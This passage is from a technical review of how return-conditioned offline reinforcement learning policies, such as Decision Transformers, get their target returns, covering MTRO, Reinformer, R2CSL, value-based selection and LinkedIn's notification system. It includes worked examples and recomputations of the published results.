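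These experiments don't include a comparison with hand-set targets. Behaviour cloning uses no target return, so beating it shows that conditioning on high returns helps, but not that sampling a new target at every step is better than using one well-chosen target per game.

### Replacing the assumed expert with counts from the data

*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) uses the published 200M model and changes only how the model gets its targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from August 2026, cites this paper and the one by Lee and colleagues as its examples of work on setting targets other than by hand.

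Tatematsu and Wachi plotted the distribution from which the original method draws its target return at the start of an episode. In both games they show, the method could draw a target between 60 and 100, although no episode in the data had achieved a return in that range. The worked example suggests the same failure. Two games are not enough to establish how common the failure is, and the plots do not show how often the method drew such a target.

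Their method, the Multi-Game Target Return Optimizer (MTRO), makes two corrections and needs no further training. The expert-frequency correction replaces the assumed exponential with a count. Tatematsu and Wachi label the last 10% of the episodes in a DQN agent's training as expert, and for each return $R$ they compute the share of episodes with that return that carry the label:

$$P_{\text{data}}(\text{expert} \mid R) = \frac{n_{\text{expert}}(R)}{N(R)},$$

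where $N(R)$ is the number of episodes with return $R$ and $n_{\text{expert}}(R)$ is the number of expert ones among them. A return that no expert episode achieved gets zero weight, so the program cannot request it. The shape also varies by game. In Amidar, the expert share looks more like a bell curve than an exponential. In Time Pilot it does rise roughly exponentially, but it stops at a far lower return than the assumed curve.

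The histogram-blending correction deals with errors in the model's prediction. Tatematsu and Wachi found that the predicted returns could differ a lot from those in the data. In Breakout, for example, the prediction leans towards lower returns than the dataset contains. MTRO therefore mixes the prediction with the dataset's histogram of episode returns. Combining both corrections, it draws the target from

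$$q(R) \propto \frac{n_{\text{expert}}(R)}{N(R)} \cdot P(R \mid h)^{1/\alpha} \cdot \left(\frac{N(R)}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)^{1 - 1/\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how badly the prediction fits:

$$\alpha = 1 + D_{\text{KL}}\left(\bar P \,\middle\|\, \frac{N}{N_{\text{total}}}\right), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_R p(R) \log \frac{p(R)}{q(R)}.$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average prediction over the first 20 steps of the episode, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the first 20 steps the program uses $\alpha = 1$, which leaves the prediction unchanged. It then computes $\alpha$ once and keeps that value until the episode ends. A divergence of 1 gives $\alpha = 2$, which weights the prediction and the histogram equally.

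The earlier example shows what this does. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 episodes, of which 500 returned 20, 500 returned 40 and none returned 90. Among the last 100 episodes, 10 returned 20 and 90 returned 40. The expert share is then 10/500 = 0.02 for a return of 20 and 90/500 = 0.18 for a return of 40, and the probability of each request is:

| Return | Original exponential | Expert frequency only ($\alpha = 1$) | Both corrections, $\alpha = 2$ | Both, $\alpha$ very large |
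|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matches the returns of the last 100 episodes exactly. When $\alpha$ is very large, the prediction drops out and $N(R)$ cancels, which leaves $n_{\text{expert}}(R)/N_{\text{total}}$. MTRO then draws the return of a random expert episode, whatever game is on the screen.

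The divergence in the definition of $\alpha$ is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a return that the data doesn't contain, and a softmax output (which turns logits into probabilities) gives every return some probability. Taken literally, the formula would put every game with a gap in its histogram in the last column. A working program presumably adds a small constant to the empty entries. The paper doesn't mention this constant, although its size would affect how much the prediction counts.

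### How large the improvement is

Tatematsu and Wachi tested the 39 of the 41 games that have a published human score, running 50 episodes per game for each method. They also tested a simpler variant that flattens an inaccurate prediction but adds no histogram. The interquartile means in the table's second column are from the paper, and those in the third are averages of the middle 21 of its 39 per-game scores. The last two columns count the games in which a method scored over 10% higher or lower than the original.

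| Method | Interquartile mean, as published | Recomputed from per-game averages | Games up over 10% | Games down over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original exponential | 1.35 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Histogram blending only | 1.37 | 0.77 | 8 | 12 |
| Expert frequency, flattened prediction | 1.59 | 0.93 | 12 | 7 |
| Expert frequency only | 1.61 | 0.98 | 12 | 9 |
| MTRO (both corrections) | 1.73 | 1.10 | 14 | 4 |

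In the published figures, MTRO improves on the original by 28%. Most of the gain comes from the expert frequency, and blending helps only when combined with it. In the recomputed figures, MTRO is still best, but the gain is 11% and neither correction helps by itself. The published means may pool individual episodes before trimming, which would give different values, but the paper doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to tell. The 1.73 should not be compared with the 126% that Lee and colleagues reported in 2022.

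The averages also hide a wide spread between games:

| Game | Original method in 2022 | Original method, rerun in 2025 | MTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,686 | 2,686 | 8,375 |
| Breakout | 291 | 246 | 327 |
| Gopher | 9,935 | 9,869 | 12,218 |
| Qbert | 13,734 | 6,065 | 6,257 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 4,689 | 3,867 |
| Frostbite | 2,436 | 2,189 | 876 |

MTRO's score on Krull is three times the rerun's, but this only restores the level that Lee and colleagues reported for the original method in 2022, which was 8,686. If MTRO had only matched the rerun on Krull, its recomputed interquartile mean would fall to 0.97, slightly below the original's 0.99.

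The rerun falls short of the 2022 scores in 33 of the 39 games, sometimes by half, and MTRO exceeds them in only 12. The evaluation conditions probably differed, for instance in the use of sticky actions. A difference that affects both methods equally wouldn't invalidate the 2025 comparison, but it makes it hard to know whether MTRO fixes the original rule or compensates for something in the new set-up.

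The Frostbite score fell by 60%, a decline too large to be chance with 50 episodes per condition. The expert-frequency correction seems to cause most of the decline, though the paper doesn't explain why. The score was 528 with that correction alone and 1,520 with blending alone.

The count of 14 improvements against 4 declines is probably the best evidence for MTRO, since no single game can dominate it. But it gives large and trivial changes equal weight. On Zaxxon, the human-normalised score rose by over a third, from 0.022 to 0.030, but was still barely better than random play. Breakout is more convincing, because its gain of 81 points is about five times the standard error.

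### Whole-episode returns in the middle of an episode

A target return at step $t$ should describe what the policy can still earn. The model's prediction does this because the model learned from returns-to-go. But MTRO's two counts, $N(R)$ and $n_{\text{expert}}(R)$, are based on the returns of complete episodes, and the program uses the same counts at every step.

Suppose every expert episode of some game returned between 60 and 80, and the player has earned 65 points and is about to lose the last life. The model may correctly predict another 3 points. But no expert episode ended with a total of 3, so MTRO gives that value zero weight whatever $\alpha$ is, and the target stays between 60 and 80. With the original exponential, the target could fall along with the prediction.

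So the correction that keeps the requested return within the data at the start of an episode can push it outside the data later. The plots that Tatematsu and Wachi offer as evidence of feasible targets cover only the beginning of episodes. Counting returns-to-go at comparable points in the recorded episodes would avoid the problem, but it would require deciding which points are comparable. The paper doesn't test this.

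The mismatch matters less in games with very high returns. If returns above 100 count as 100, a long game of Enduro has at least 100 still to come almost until it ends, so a constant request for 100 is accurate for most of the game. MTRO may be making such a request. In Crazy Climber, Enduro and Name This Game, all three methods that use the expert frequency have identical averages and standard deviations. One would expect this if every expert return counted as 100, so that the program could only request 100, and if the runs shared their random seeds. The scores in these games are 0.2% to 8% above those of the original method, so a fixed request seems to do about as well there as a new draw at every step.

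### Calling the last tenth of the episodes expert

Tatematsu and Wachi acknowledge that their definition of expert data is debatable and that some tasks may have no expert data. The definition has an advantage over selecting episodes by return, because a beginner's lucky score early in training doesn't count as expert, and a return that agents often achieved both early and late gets only moderate weight. Lee and colleagues did select by return for their filtering experiment, taking the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns. If expert data were defined that way, the expert share would be 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and the program would draw from the part of the prediction above the threshold.

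Late episodes are expert only if the agent that produced the data kept improving. If a DQN agent's performance collapsed towards the end of training, MTRO would label the poor late episodes as expert. If the agent stopped improving early, the last tenth would resemble most of the earlier episodes, and the expert share would hardly favour high returns.

Many offline datasets don't record a learning process. A D4RL medium dataset comes from one fixed policy, so its last 10% of episodes are no better than its first. The expert share would then be about one tenth at every return, apart from noise, and would cancel when the program rescales the probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$, the program would sample from the model's unshifted prediction, which for an ideal model amounts to behaviour cloning. MTRO therefore suits replay data from an improving agent, while a learned upper quantile of the return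 needs neither expert labels nor episodes in training order.

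## Predicting the highest return the data supports

A deployer without expert labels can train a second predictor alongside the policy. For each state, this predictor outputs a return-to-go close to the highest in the dataset from that state, and the program uses that value as the policy's target. The policy doesn't change, and nobody has to supply an expert's score or run the policy to test candidate targets.

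If there were few states, a lookup table could store the highest return recorded from each one. In a locomotion dataset, though, almost no state occurs twice, so the table would usually have only one return to choose from. A network has to pool similar states, and with ordinary squared error it would predict their average return. The methods below penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so that the prediction falls near the top of the range instead.

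### Quantile and expectile regression

Write $f$ for the prediction, $g$ for a recorded return-to-go and $u = g - f$ for the difference. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the two usual losses are

$$L_{\text{quantile}}(u) = \left|\alpha - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|\,|u|, \qquad L_{\text{expectile}}(u) = \left|\alpha - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|\,u^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. An underestimate gets weight $\alpha$ and an overestimate gets $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.99$, predicting 5 too low therefore costs 99 times as much as predicting 5 too high. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the quantile loss gives the median and the expectile loss gives the mean.

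The quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss, is smallest at the $\alpha$-quantile, the value with a share $\alpha$ of the returns at or below it. Only the order of the returns matters. The expectile loss also takes their distances into account, and its best prediction satisfies

$$\alpha \sum_{g > f} (g - f) = (1-\alpha) \sum_{g < f} (f - g).$$

For the returns 10, 16 and 35 at $\alpha = 0.9$, this becomes $0.9\,(35 - f) = 0.1\,[(f-10) + (f-16)]$, so $f = 31.0$. The table gives the predictions for this list and for a longer one with 49 returns of 20 and one of 90.

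| $\alpha$ | 10, 16, 35: quantile | 10, 16, 35: expectile | 49 × 20, 1 × 90: quantile | 49 × 20, 1 × 90: expectile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 20.3 | 20 | 21.4 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 31.0 | 20 | 30.9 |
| 0.99 | 35 | 34.6 | 90 | 66.8 |
| 0.999 | 35 | 34.96 | 90 | 86.7 |

Both predictions move towards the maximum as $\alpha$ rises. The quantile jumps from one recorded return to another, as it does from 20 to 90 at $\alpha = 0.98$ in the longer list. The expectile rises smoothly through values such as 66.8 that no trajectory achieved.

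### Reinformer

*Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) builds expectile regression into a Decision Transformer. As in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, the state comes before the return in the input sequence, and the model predicts both the return-to-go and the action. The training loss is the expectile loss on the return plus the usual loss on the action, weighted equally. At run time, the model predicts a return from the current state and history, then uses it as the target when predicting the action. It predicts a new target at each step instead of subtracting the reward from the previous one.

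The motivating example is a maze with two recorded trajectories that cross. One begins at the start and earns no reward, and the other begins elsewhere and reaches the goal, for a return of 1. A good policy would follow the first trajectory to the crossing and then the second to the goal, which researchers call stitching. An ordinary Decision Transformer has trouble stitching whichever return the user requests. No trajectory from the start returned 1, so requesting 1 there might send the policy into a nearby bomb. Requesting 0 takes it safely to the crossing, but it has received no reward by then, so the target is still 0 and the policy turns away from the goal. An ideal predictor of the highest supported return outputs 0 at the start and 1 at the crossing.

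The paper proves that the best prediction under the expectile loss never exceeds the highest return-to-go in the data, and approaches it as $\alpha \to 1$. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the predicted targets can't be out of distribution. That is too strong, because the theorem only rules out targets above the maximum. A target can be below the maximum and still be far from any recorded return, as 66.8 is in the table. The theorem also assumes a perfect minimiser of the loss, which a trained network may not be.

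In their most useful experiment, Zhuang and colleagues ran the same model with the dataset maximum as its initial target instead of a predicted one. The model scored 19% higher with predicted targets on the smaller AntMaze mazes, where the data includes complete routes to the goal, and 70% higher on the medium mazes, which require stitching. Training was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the targets. But the 70% gain is probably a rise from only about 7 to 12 on a 100-point scale. Implicit Q-learning, a value-based offline method, scored around 80 on the same data.

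### R2CSL and the best recorded return-to-go

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, turned the same idea into a method with guarantees, called R2CSL. They train an ordinary return-conditioned policy and, separately, a small network that estimates

$$f^\star(s,h) = \text{the highest return-to-go that } \beta \text{ can produce from state } s \text{ at step } h.$$

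At run time, the program computes this estimate at every step and gives it as the target to the policy, which can be RvS or a Decision Transformer.

Their example has one state and three recorded trajectories, each of which repeats a single action for three steps. The table lists the rewards, with the returns-to-go in parentheses.

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 (80) | 0 (10) | 10 (10) |
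| B | 65 (81) | 15 (16) | 1 (1) |
| C | 40 (75) | 20 (35) | 15 (15) |

If the user requests the dataset maximum of 81 and the program subtracts rewards, the policy plays B three times and gets 81. R2CSL instead requests the highest return-to-go in each column, which is 81, then 35, then 15. The policy then plays B, C, C and earns 65 + 20 + 15 = 100. This return is higher than that of any recorded trajectory, although every requested return appears in the data.

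The best sequence is actually A, C, C, which earns 105. R2CSL misses it because A's label of 80 includes the poor moves that followed A in the recording. Liu and colleagues also describe a fix, which relabels the data from the last step backwards with

$$\tilde g_h = \max\left\{\, r_h + f^\star(s_{h+1}, h+1),\;\; r_h + \tilde g_{h+1} \right\}.$$

A's label then becomes 70 + 35 = 105, and the policy starts with A. In a deterministic environment with $H$ steps, repeating the relabelling $H-1$ times (with $f^\star$ updated after each pass) yields the best policy that uses only actions from the data. The paper's proof describes this procedure as dynamic programming, so the supervised approach gets its full stitching ability from the same backward computation of values that conventional reinforcement learning relies on.

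### What the R2CSL theorems assume

Without relabelling, R2CSL promises less. Its ideal policy does at least as well as any supported initial target followed by subtraction, and the proof relies on deterministic dynamics. The policy trained on $N$ trajectories approaches this ideal at a rate that depends on how well the data covers the requested returns:

$$J(\pi^\star_\beta) - J(\hat\pi) \le O\left(\frac{C H^2}{c}\left(\sqrt{b}\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)\right).$$

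$J$ is the expected return, $\pi^\star_\beta$ the ideal policy and $\hat\pi$ the trained one. In every state, the behaviour policy must obtain the best return $f^\star$ with probability at least $c$, called the return coverage. $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits a state than the behaviour policy does. The model comes from a finite class $\Pi$ with approximation error $\varepsilon$ and log-probabilities that differ by at most $b$. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ once $N$ is large enough for the data to contain the best returns.

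Halving the coverage $c$ doubles the bound, and halving the part that depends on $N$ takes 16 times as much data. If the best return is a rare outlier, $c$ is small and the bound is loose. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the predictor outputs a return that has very few examples in the policy's training data.

Another theorem shows that quantile regression recovers the ideal policy exactly if $\alpha > 1 - c/2$, given enough data, a deterministic environment and no two actions with the same return from the same state. Expectile regression does not have this property. The returns-to-go at step 2 of the example are 10, 16 and 35, and the expectile stays below 35 for every $\alpha < 1$. A prediction of 34.6 matches nothing in the data for a policy that works by counting, but it is nearly the same input as 35 for a neural network, so the practical difference is small. With a Decision Transformer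 as the policy, the two losses gave average scores of 76.5 and 76.4 over nine D4RL locomotion datasets.

The $\alpha$ needed did depend on coverage in a simulated maze where a policy must stitch together two kinds of trajectory. When 10% of the trajectories led to the goal, the method succeeded at $\alpha = 0.95$ and failed at 0.85. When only 1% did, it failed at 0.90 and needed 0.99.

### Comparison with RvS at three fixed targets

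Liu and colleagues compared R2CSL with plain RvS, which they ran at normalised targets of 70, 90 and 110 on every dataset. The table shows their results for $\alpha = 0.99$ with the quantile loss. The last column repeats the scores that Emmons and colleagues obtained by tuning the target for each dataset.

| Dataset | RvS, 70 | RvS, 90 | RvS, 110 | R2CSL | RvS, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 | 41.6 |
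| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 85.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Hopper medium | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 | 53.0 | 60.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 52.5 | 53.5 | 34.3 | 53.3 | 73.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 | 100.8 | 101.7 |
| Walker2d medium | 70.9 | 72.3 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 41.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 44.9 | 60.6 |
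| Walker2d medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 | 106.0 |
| Average | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 66.9 | 71.7 |

R2CSL's average is at least 8.7 points higher than that of any of the three fixed targets. No fixed target suits every dataset. A target of 110 is the best of the three on Walker2d medium-expert but the worst on HalfCheetah medium. R2CSL comes close to the best of the three in both cases without any trial runs.

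The learned target has much less of an advantage over a user who can search for a good target. RvS averages 65.2 with the best of the three targets for each dataset, compared with 66.9 for R2CSL. The whole gap comes from HalfCheetah medium-replay, where all three targets are far too high. With a target of 40 on that dataset, Emmons and colleagues did about as well as R2CSL. Their tuned targets also give a higher overall average than R2CSL, although the scores come from different training runs. The learned target therefore seems to replace most of the search, but not to do better than a thorough one.

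### How high to set the level

R2CSL removes the choice of a target return but introduces the choice of $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues tried three values:

| R2CSL score | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.99$ | $\alpha = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile, average of nine datasets | 57.9 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Quantile, average of nine datasets | 62.1 | 66.9 | 69.3 |
| Quantile, Hopper medium-replay | 34.1 | 53.3 | 72.6 |
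| Quantile, Walker2d medium-replay | 16.6 | 44.9 | 55.6 |
| Quantile, Hopper medium-expert | 104.0 | 100.8 | 92.2 |
| Expectile, Hopper medium | 57.0 | 54.5 | 46.4 |

The paper states that the quantile version doesn't improve further at 0.999, but its reported average rises by 2.4 points. The gain comes from the replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, where good trajectories are rare and a lower level would miss them. On Hopper medium-expert, half the data is expert play, so 0.9 is already high enough. Using 0.999 there only adds noise, and the spread over five seeds grew from 7.7 to 30.8.

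Liu and colleagues blame extreme outliers for the expectile version's losses at 0.999. Zhuang and colleagues found that Reinformer's scores generally improved with the level but could also decline at 0.999, perhaps because the model overfitted to a few very large returns. On HalfCheetah medium, the predicted return at that level was too high and no longer fell to zero by the end of the episode, though this didn't hurt the score.

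A user who can't run tests should probably start at 0.99. That value was never the worst of the three on average, and a single setting worked reasonably well on all nine datasets, whereas no single target return did.

### Choosing the target with a value function

A high quantile doesn't show whether a return comes from good play or depends on luck. Suppose one action leads to a return of 20 in 49 cases out of 50 and, by chance, to 90 in the remaining case, while a second action always leads to 40. At a high enough quantile, the predictor outputs 90. The policy then picks the first action, because only that action ever preceded a 90, and averages 21.4. Liu and colleagues concede that their method can fail in stochastic environments for this reason.

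An action-value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected return after an action, so its value would be 21.4 for the gamble and 40 for the safe action. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) therefore condition the policy on $Q$ instead of on the realised return. They work mainly on tasks where the user specifies a goal, and define the reward so that $Q$ equals the discounted probability of reaching it. They estimate this probability for the behaviour policy with a generative model (a conditional variational autoencoder), then use expectile regression to estimate the highest value among the actions in the data.

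In Lei and colleagues' example, moving up from the starting state leads to a junction. One recorded trajectory continues from there to the goal and another to a dead end, so moving up has a value of ½. Moving right never leads to the goal and has a value of 0. The target is the higher value, ½, and a policy conditioned on it moves up. The maximum is taken only over the current action, because the value of ½ is calculated on the assumption that the behaviour policy makes all later decisions. Lei and colleagues report better results than earlier supervised methods on datasets that require stitching. Their theorem, like Reinformer's, concerns the limit $\alpha \to 1$, and it also assumes accurate estimates of $Q$.

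The Q-value regularized Transformer, or QT, uses values to choose between ready-made targets. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start an episode with several candidate targets $g^1, \dots, g^m$. At each step the policy proposes one action per candidate, and the program carries out

$$a_t = \arg\max_{i} Q\left(s_t, a_t^i\right), \qquad a_t^i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g_t^i, \text{history}).$$

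It then subtracts the reward from every candidate. An unsupported candidate does no harm as long as $Q$ gives its action a low value. This condition can fail because value functions trained offline tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data.

QT averaged 89.8 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with about 76 for R2CSL with a Decision Transformer. The choice of target may explain only part of the difference, because QT's training loss also rewards the policy for actions with high values. When Liu and colleagues combined their predicted target with QT's way of training the policy, the average rose to about 85. On the AntMaze medium-diverse data, the same change raised the score from about 3 to about 50. Using a learned value function in training evidently improves results beyond what a better target alone achieves.

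### Asking for more than before

A predicted maximum also keeps the program from requesting a higher return than any trajectory achieved, even if the policy would play better with such a target. Stitching can still raise the achieved return above the dataset maximum, as with the 100 points in the R2CSL example, but only by recombining recorded moves.

Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this limit with a relative target. Their transformer sees all of its previous episodes of the same game, and improves from one to the next without any change to its weights. It receives two targets. The cross-episode target for episode $k$ is

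$$\tilde c_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if episode } k \text{ returns more than every earlier episode,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the program always sets it to 1. The in-episode target is an ordinary return-to-go. A separate model predicts its distribution $p$, and the program samples from

$$q(c) \propto p(c) \left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}\right)^{\kappa},$$

which is expert-return sampling with a power in place of the exponential. After each episode, the program replaces the sampled targets in the history with the returns that actually followed.

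Dai and colleagues tested this on 9-by-9 grid worlds in which the agent has to find an invisible goal, or a key and then a door. The agent learned to solve new games within tens of episodes, although the training data came from a policy that made random mistakes and never learned. A transformer trained on the same sequences without any returns ended up performing slightly worse than that policy. Conditioning on returns therefore matters here, though this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two targets.

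The relative target can be set without a reward scale or an estimate of the achievable return. It eventually becomes impossible to meet, because no episode can beat a perfect one. Even so, the agent's choices in the experiments became steadily less random over the episodes.

### Requesting a quantile at LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses a return-conditioned policy to decide whether to send a user a push notification, a badge on the app icon or nothing. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which handles about 100,000 queries per second. It has several rewards, including predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty for sending too much, each with its own return-to-go over a limited horizon.

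Setting one initial target and subtracting rewards wouldn't work here, since some rewards, such as clicks, arrive only after the next decision is due. The model instead predicts several quantiles of each return-to-go from the user's history and current state, using the pinball loss. Operators request a level, such as 0.7, and the program converts it into a return for that user at that moment. For a level $\alpha$ between two trained levels $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$, it interpolates:

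$$\hat R(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha_u - \alpha}{\alpha_u - \alpha_l}\, \hat Q(\alpha_l) + \frac{\alpha - \alpha_l}{\alpha_u - \alpha_l}\, \hat Q(\alpha_u).$$

A raw return of 3 might be modest for a daily visitor and unrealistic for someone who opens the app once a month, whereas the 0.7 quantile is a fairly good outcome for both. But each reward has its own quantile, so the data may still not support the combination. For example, many visits and few notifications may each be common but rarely occur together.

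In offline tests, the best model predicted the recorded action 96.7% of the time and had a pinball loss of 0.358 over the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles. The accuracy only measures imitation of the old policy, so the online tests are more informative. Each test ran a new policy on 2% of users for a week and compared it with the existing system, which used conservative Q-learning, a value-based method.

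| Change | Sessions | Notifications sent | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system against the old one | +0.72% | −1.68% | not significant |
| Basic Decision Transformer, constant target | +0.51% | −0.31% | −0.66% |
| Adding predicted targets | not significant | −1.18% | +0.43% |
| Adding a longer history | +0.21% | −0.19% | not significant |

The constant target was the 70th percentile of each return within a group of users. Replacing it with predicted targets did not significantly change sessions, but it accounted for most of the drop in notifications and recovered much of the lost click-through rate. The basic Decision Transformer's advantage over the old system is harder to interpret, because the transformer also used many more input features.

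Ocejo and colleagues still had to tune the levels, and used live tests to do it. In one series, they raised the level for the click reward alone, and the actual click-through rate rose consistently with the requested quantile.

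## Updating the target during an episode, and where it leaves the data

A policy that subtracts each reward from its target needs no return predictor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as closed-loop control, because the model receives an updated target after every step and never commits to a whole plan. The updated target is arithmetically correct, but it may never have appeared with the current state in the training data, even if the target and the state are each common there.

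### A ten-step example

In a deterministic game of ten steps that pays at most 10 points per step, the return cannot exceed 100. Suppose a user requests a return of 120 and the policy plays perfectly.

| Steps played | Remaining target | Most that can still be earned | Requested average per remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 12 |
| 5 | 70 | 50 | 14 |
| 8 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

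Every perfect trajectory in this game has the label 30 with three steps to go, but no trajectory can have it with one step to go. A Decision Transformer can distinguish these cases because its input encodes the timestep. In the RvS form (last column), the requested average climbs from 12 to 30, moving further above the training labels, none of which exceeds 10. A user could avoid the climb by holding the average at 12 throughout, but the target would then not account for the rewards already received.

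The excess of 20 never disappears. Write $V_t$ for the most that anyone could still earn from step $t$. Subtraction then gives

$$g_{t+1} - V_{t+1} = (g_t - V_t) + (V_t - r_t - V_{t+1}).$$

The last bracket measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, so it is zero for the best action and positive for any other. In a deterministic game, the excess therefore stays constant under perfect play and grows with every mistake. It can shrink only if the environment is random and the agent gets lucky.

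Reasonable targets can run into the same problem. Chen and colleagues set a target of 20 in Pong, where a player needs 21 points to win and each point adds 1 to the return or subtracts 1 from it. The policy can concede only one point and still meet that target. If the opponent scores the first two, the target rises to 22 with at most 21 left to earn, and it stays at least one point too high until the game ends.

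An excess isn't necessarily harmful. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* used a target of 7,200 for Hopper, about twice an expert's return, so even an expert-level run nears its end with about 3,600 points still requested when only a few can still be earned. Its policy nevertheless scored 111.1 on the medium-expert data, slightly above the expert. The excess may matter more when training continues on new episodes. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* concludes from a theoretical analysis that a target far from the expected return hampers such fine-tuning.

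### Early failure, early success and a target already met

Now suppose the user requests 80 in the same game, which good play can achieve.

| Play so far | Remaining target | Most that can still be earned | Requested average per remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps earning nothing | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| Five steps earning 8 each | 40 | 50 | 8 |
| Five perfect steps | 30 | 50 | 6 |
| Eight perfect steps | 0 | 20 | 0 |
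| Nine perfect steps | −10 | 10 | −10 |

After five wasted steps, the policy can no longer earn the remaining target return. In an ordinary control loop, a larger error produces a stronger correction. A higher remaining target can have that effect here only if the training data contains trajectories that recovered from a bad start, and no trajectory can have recovered enough to reach this target.

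Five perfect steps earn 50 points and reduce the target from 80 to 30, which is attainable and may well be common in the data. But with five steps left, a target of 30 labels play that earned 6 points per step, so an ideal model now plays worse than before. The episode ends with the requested 80 points, although 100 were available. This is a failure only if the user wanted as many points as possible and meant 80 as a guess.

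Once the policy has met the target, the remaining target is zero, and any further reward makes it negative. If rewards are never negative, a negative target matches no label in the training data, and a zero target matches only steps after which the recorded play earned nothing more. In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, very low returns-to-go occur mainly just before a fall or close to the time limit. A hopper that meets its target early therefore receives values like those that preceded falls in the training data. In Pong, by contrast, negative returns-to-go are common because the player can lose points.

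The guarantee for deterministic environments implies that an ideal policy never encounters an unfamiliar pair of state and target if the data contains the requested return. A trained network only approximates this policy, so small errors accumulate in the target, though they need not become large. The target left after the last step equals the requested return minus the achieved return. Chen and colleagues found that these two returns nearly matched on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so the remaining target in those runs must have finished near zero on average.

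### When the rewards arrive

These examples give a reward at every step. If the ten-step game gave all its reward at the end, a target of 120 would stay at 120, and perfect play would still earn 100. The excess would be the same 20 points, but the target would stay at 1.2 times what the policy could earn, whereas with dense rewards the ratio rises to 3.

A late reward also makes the target less informative. Dense rewards reduce the remaining target as the policy collects them, so it reflects how much the policy has already earned. If the only reward comes at the end, the target is the same after good and bad play, and the model has to infer from the state and history how the episode is going. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, observe that the return then acts as a fixed goal. The target stays at the value for success even if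 the policy has already made success impossible.

Subtraction is also unsuitable for a stream of rewards with no final step. In LinkedIn's notification system, Ocejo and colleagues define the return-to-go over a moving window of future steps:

$$R_t = \sum_{l=0}^{H} \gamma^l r_{t+l}, \qquad R_{t+1} = \frac{R_t - r_t}{\gamma} + \gamma^H r_{t+H+1}.$$

$H$ sets the length of the window, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The second equation follows from the first, and its last term is the new reward that enters the window as an old one leaves. For example, if a user yields one point per step, $H = 9$ and $\gamma = 1$, the label is 10 at every step. Subtracting each reward from the target would lower it from 10 to 9, then 8, and to zero after ten steps, even though the user had not changed. Ocejo and colleagues also wanted to keep the target from moving far from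 the returns in the data.

### Drift in the history

A Decision Transformer also takes the recent history as input, so its input can leave the training data in more ways. In training, the history comes from recorded trajectories, but at run time it consists of the policy's own actions and their consequences. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting drift "rollout context mismatch".

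They measure it with a separate network that predicts the next state from the history and the action. They train this network on the offline data, freeze it, and then track its average error over recent steps. Their threshold is the 95th percentile of the same average on held-out recordings. When an ordinary Decision Transformer ran in a medium-sized maze from D4RL's Maze2D tasks, the error stayed above the threshold for long stretches, more often later in the episode.

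It is unclear how much the target contributes to this, because the predictor receives returns, states and actions together. In this maze the agent earns no reward until it reaches the goal, so subtracting rewards can't change the target before then. The early drift must come from the states and actions, or from the same target persisting at later timesteps.

As a remedy, Gautam and colleagues propose computing four candidate actions at each step, from the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of history. The method discards any history length whose recent prediction error exceeds the threshold, then uses a learned value function to choose among the remaining actions. If no length passes, it uses the shortest. Compared with choosing by the value function alone, this cut the longest stretch of high error in the medium maze to about an eighth of its length and raised the score.

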